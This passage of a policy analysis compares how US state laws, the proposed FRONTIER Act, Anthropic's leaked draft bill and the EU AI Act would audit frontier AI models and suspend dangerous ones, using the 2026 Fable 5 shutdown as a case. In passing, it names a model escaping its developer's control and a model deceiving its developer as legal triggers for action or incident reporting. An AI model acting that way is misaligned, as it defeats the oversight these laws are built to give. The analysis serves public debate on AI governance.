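Auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them, and the laws and bills guard against this to different degrees. Illinois forbids financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators accept payment from the lab as long as the amount did not depend on the result, and would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

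Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a license. An applicant would have to submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

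Another provision of the bill weakens these incentives. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe without clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, because few organisations would agree to judge catastrophic risks if one mistake could bankrupt them. But without the fear of lawsuits, a careless verifier mainly risks losing its license, a decision made by an official whom the administration can replace.

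Each developer would also still choose its own verifier. An experiment in Gujarat, India, led by the economist Esther Duflo, tested a stronger remedy by assigning pollution auditors to industrial plants at random, paying them from a common fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Frontier AI has too few developers and auditors for random assignment to work as smoothly, but a regulator could still choose the auditor and collect the fee.

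### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page text never names the company, but Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite part of it. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and would have outside evaluators grade them every 180 days.

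Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would leave officials far less discretion than the FRONTIER Act does. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

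The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could make the law stricter. Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on security at AI companies and on models that break out of containment.

Anthropic had taken a tougher position in June, when it proposed giving the government legal authority to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the draft that Anthropic fears what the government might do to it more than it fears the government failing to control everyone. That fear is understandable so soon after the Fable 5 shutdown. But Commerce would have struggled to meet the draft's standard of proof for Fable 5, so the draft is weak evidence that Anthropic wants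 to be bound.

### The European Union: broad duties and a political enforcer

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. For models that pose a "systemic risk", the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The act states these duties in a few lines, and a code of practice spells out what they require. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

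Coverage is more flexible than under the FRONTIER Act. The developer of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the act, and can raise or lower the threshold.

The AI Office, which supervises these models, is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency. Member states may not instruct the Commission, but it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the covered companies are based, so it could be tempted to treat them leniently for reasons unrelated to safety. EU law requires member states to give their telecoms and energy regulators more independence than the EU has given the AI Office.

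### A dangerous model that is already on sale

Suppose a model has been on sale for a month when outside researchers find an easy way to make it write working attacks on hospital networks. Nobody has misused it yet, and the developer thinks the danger is exaggerated. Fable 5 was in much the same position in June 2026.

| Design | Who can act, and how fast | On what proof | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
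| California, New York and Illinois | The laws create no power to take the model off sale; the attorney general can sue for a fine, which takes months | The developer broke its own framework or missed a duty to publish or report | The ordinary courts |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, the same day | A preliminary judgement that catastrophe is imminent, then a written finding | A hearing first, and a federal court once the order is final |
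| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, once Commerce has prepared its case | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | A judge weighs the evidence before any suspension |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, usually after an evaluation, with no set deadline | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | The EU's courts |
| US practice in 2026 | The Commerce Secretary, with about 90 minutes' notice | None that the public has seen | None in the order or the letters |

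The states' deadlines for reporting incidents are of limited help when someone discovers that a model has a new ability. California defines a critical safety incident as a catastrophe that has caused harm, a theft of weights or loss of control that has injured someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes the model more dangerous, so discovering a new ability doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents in nearly the same way, but it fills this gap by requiring the verifier to report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier assessment. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

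In the EU, the AI Office would probably start by asking for documents and testing the model. The Commission can then tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process is slow for a threat that might harm hospitals within days, though the developer might agree to a fix much earlier to avoid the fine.

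### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act's main advantage over a system that goes to court first is speed. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and can skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if there is no time for them. Anyone who breaks the order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators face up to ten years in prison.

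In return, the Secretary works against several deadlines:

- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of proof.
- A final order requires a written statement of the facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
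- If the developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer has met those conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. This limits hold-up. Had the bill been law in June, the Secretary could not have kept an order against Anthropic in force to obtain promises unrelated to the danger.

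The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions for security. A provisional order that lapses can stay unpublished, so other developers might learn nothing from it. An order can also restrict a model to particular people, so the Secretary could still draw up a list of approved customers, as officials did in June. The list would last only as long as the order, and the Secretary could impose it only on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

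Under the bill, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary makes it final, except on constitutional claims. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have begun and ended without any judge considering whether the evidence was good enough. For a lab three months ahead of its rivals, 45 days is half the period in which its model is most profitable.

The bill would also have weakened Anthropic's defence in June that less capable models could produce the same results. It exempts information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model.

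Should a dangerous model stay on sale while a court decides, or go off sale first? Let p be the chance that it really is dangerous, H the harm it would then do each day, and B the benefit lost each day if a safe model is off the market. Suspending it first is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If p is 10%, suspending the model is better only when the daily harm is more than nine times the daily benefit. The length of the proceedings does not affect this threshold, because delay multiplies both sides equally. With B at 1, H at 30 and a 20-day wait, the average loss is 60 if the model stays on sale and 18 if it is suspended. If H is only 3, the average loss from leaving it on sale falls to 6, while the loss from suspending it is still 18. So the objection that courts are too slow is strongest for the most dangerous models, and for ordinary ones a court should rule before any suspension.

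Anthropic's draft has the judge weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model on sale (H). The omission matters less because Commerce must already have proved an imminent risk of mass harm. But a judge who found that risk real but unlikely would have instructions about the harm of suspension and none about H.

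Congress could let the Secretary act quickly but require a judge to review the action soon afterwards. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents but must then apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would have let the government act on the first evening and required it to bring the Fable 5 evidence before a judge by June 19.

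### The designs on the six tests

| Design | Who decides? | Published criteria? | Reasons? | Appeal? | Who can change the criteria? | Can the outcome depend on the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, then an elected attorney general and a court | Yes for duties; each developer sets its own danger thresholds | Developers justify changes; courts give judgments | Courts | The legislature; each developer for its own framework | Somewhat, through whom the attorney general sues |
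| RAISE Act | As in California, plus an office under the governor | Yes, including any rules the office writes | As in California | Courts | The legislature and the office | Somewhat |
| SB 315 | As in California, plus an auditor the developer hires | As in California | Published audit summaries as well | Courts | As in California | Somewhat, also through the choice of auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary and licensed verifiers | Yes, but the central test is broad | Yes, though some provisional orders stay unpublished | A hearing, then a court | The Under Secretary, after public comment; coverage thresholds can only rise | Harder than today, but possible for up to 45 days |
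| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Yes | Yes | A judge decides before any suspension | Congress only | Least likely |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, through the act and the code | Yes | EU courts | The Commission within limits; otherwise the legislature | Possible, since trade and politics reach the Commission |
| US practice in 2026 | The Commerce Secretary and White House offices | No | Rarely | Only by suing without a set procedure | One official, within days | Yes |

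Anthropic's draft does best on five of the tests but has the least room to adapt. That is a serious fault in a field where early thresholds went out of date within two or three years. The draft also protects the promise to let safe models through much better than the threat to stop unsafe ones. The FRONTIER Act protects both, but more loosely. It is weakest on the first test, because the president can dismiss the Secretary, who could still punish a disfavoured company for six weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence.

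The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop any other action of that kind. But a future Secretary might keep using export controls by giving a reason like the one in Secretary Lutnick's June letter, which cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation would probably fall outside the bill.

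### Can anyone rely on these statutes?

A statute is harder to change than a letter from a cabinet secretary, but legislatures break promises too. The EU has already postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies needed were late. EU lawmakers then moved the date to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

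The delay was reasonable, since companies could not follow standards that did not exist. It also hurt companies that had prepared on time, just as the D.C. Circuit feared that a late retreat on car emissions would hurt Ford. The dates for developers of general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission gained its power to fine them in August 2026 as planned. The EU has kept its commitments to frontier developers so far, but they have seen it postpone a deadline that many companies could not meet.

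American states change course quickly as well. New York rewrote RAISE nine months before it was to take effect. In September 2026 Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models from the bill he vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can drop the order.

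The larger threat to state laws comes from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, but an act of Congress can, and both current proposals would. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the Obernolte–Trahan draft, as it stood in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override only state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but with no end date.

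A good argument for one national law is that a developer cannot easily sell a different model in each state, and three sets of audits and reporting forms would take up staff who could be testing models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should override state law only if it enacts something at least as strong as the company's own framework. Critics said the company's leaked draft failed that test, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

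The order in which a law's parts take effect matters as much as their strength. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the June draft could remove state laws before federal standards and qualified assessors existed. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw. It would override state requirements as soon as it became law, but give developers a year to publish federal frameworks. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one. An administration that disliked the audits could keep the federal duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody, while Illinois would be unable to enforce its own audits. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

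Officials could also enforce the act weakly. A developer can sue if the Secretary restricts its model unlawfully, but nobody can sue if the Secretary ignores a dangerous one. State attorneys general may seek fines for missing reports or assessments, but if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could file first and proceed slowly.

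This uncertainty already affects the states' laws. Illinois's SB 315 leaves 18 months between signature and the first audits so that developers and auditors can prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If preparing late costs 50% more than preparing early, as in the safeguards example, a developer can expect to save money by starting early only if it thinks the law is at least two-thirds likely to survive until 2028. An organisation deciding whether to train auditors for Illinois must also judge whether the law will survive, and it would have no other customers if the law did not.

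Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

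According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, House Democrats had planned to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won back the chamber. Their victory in November makes that committee more likely. But any bill Congress has not passed lapses when the session ends on January 3, 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department keeps the export-control powers it used against Anthropic in June.
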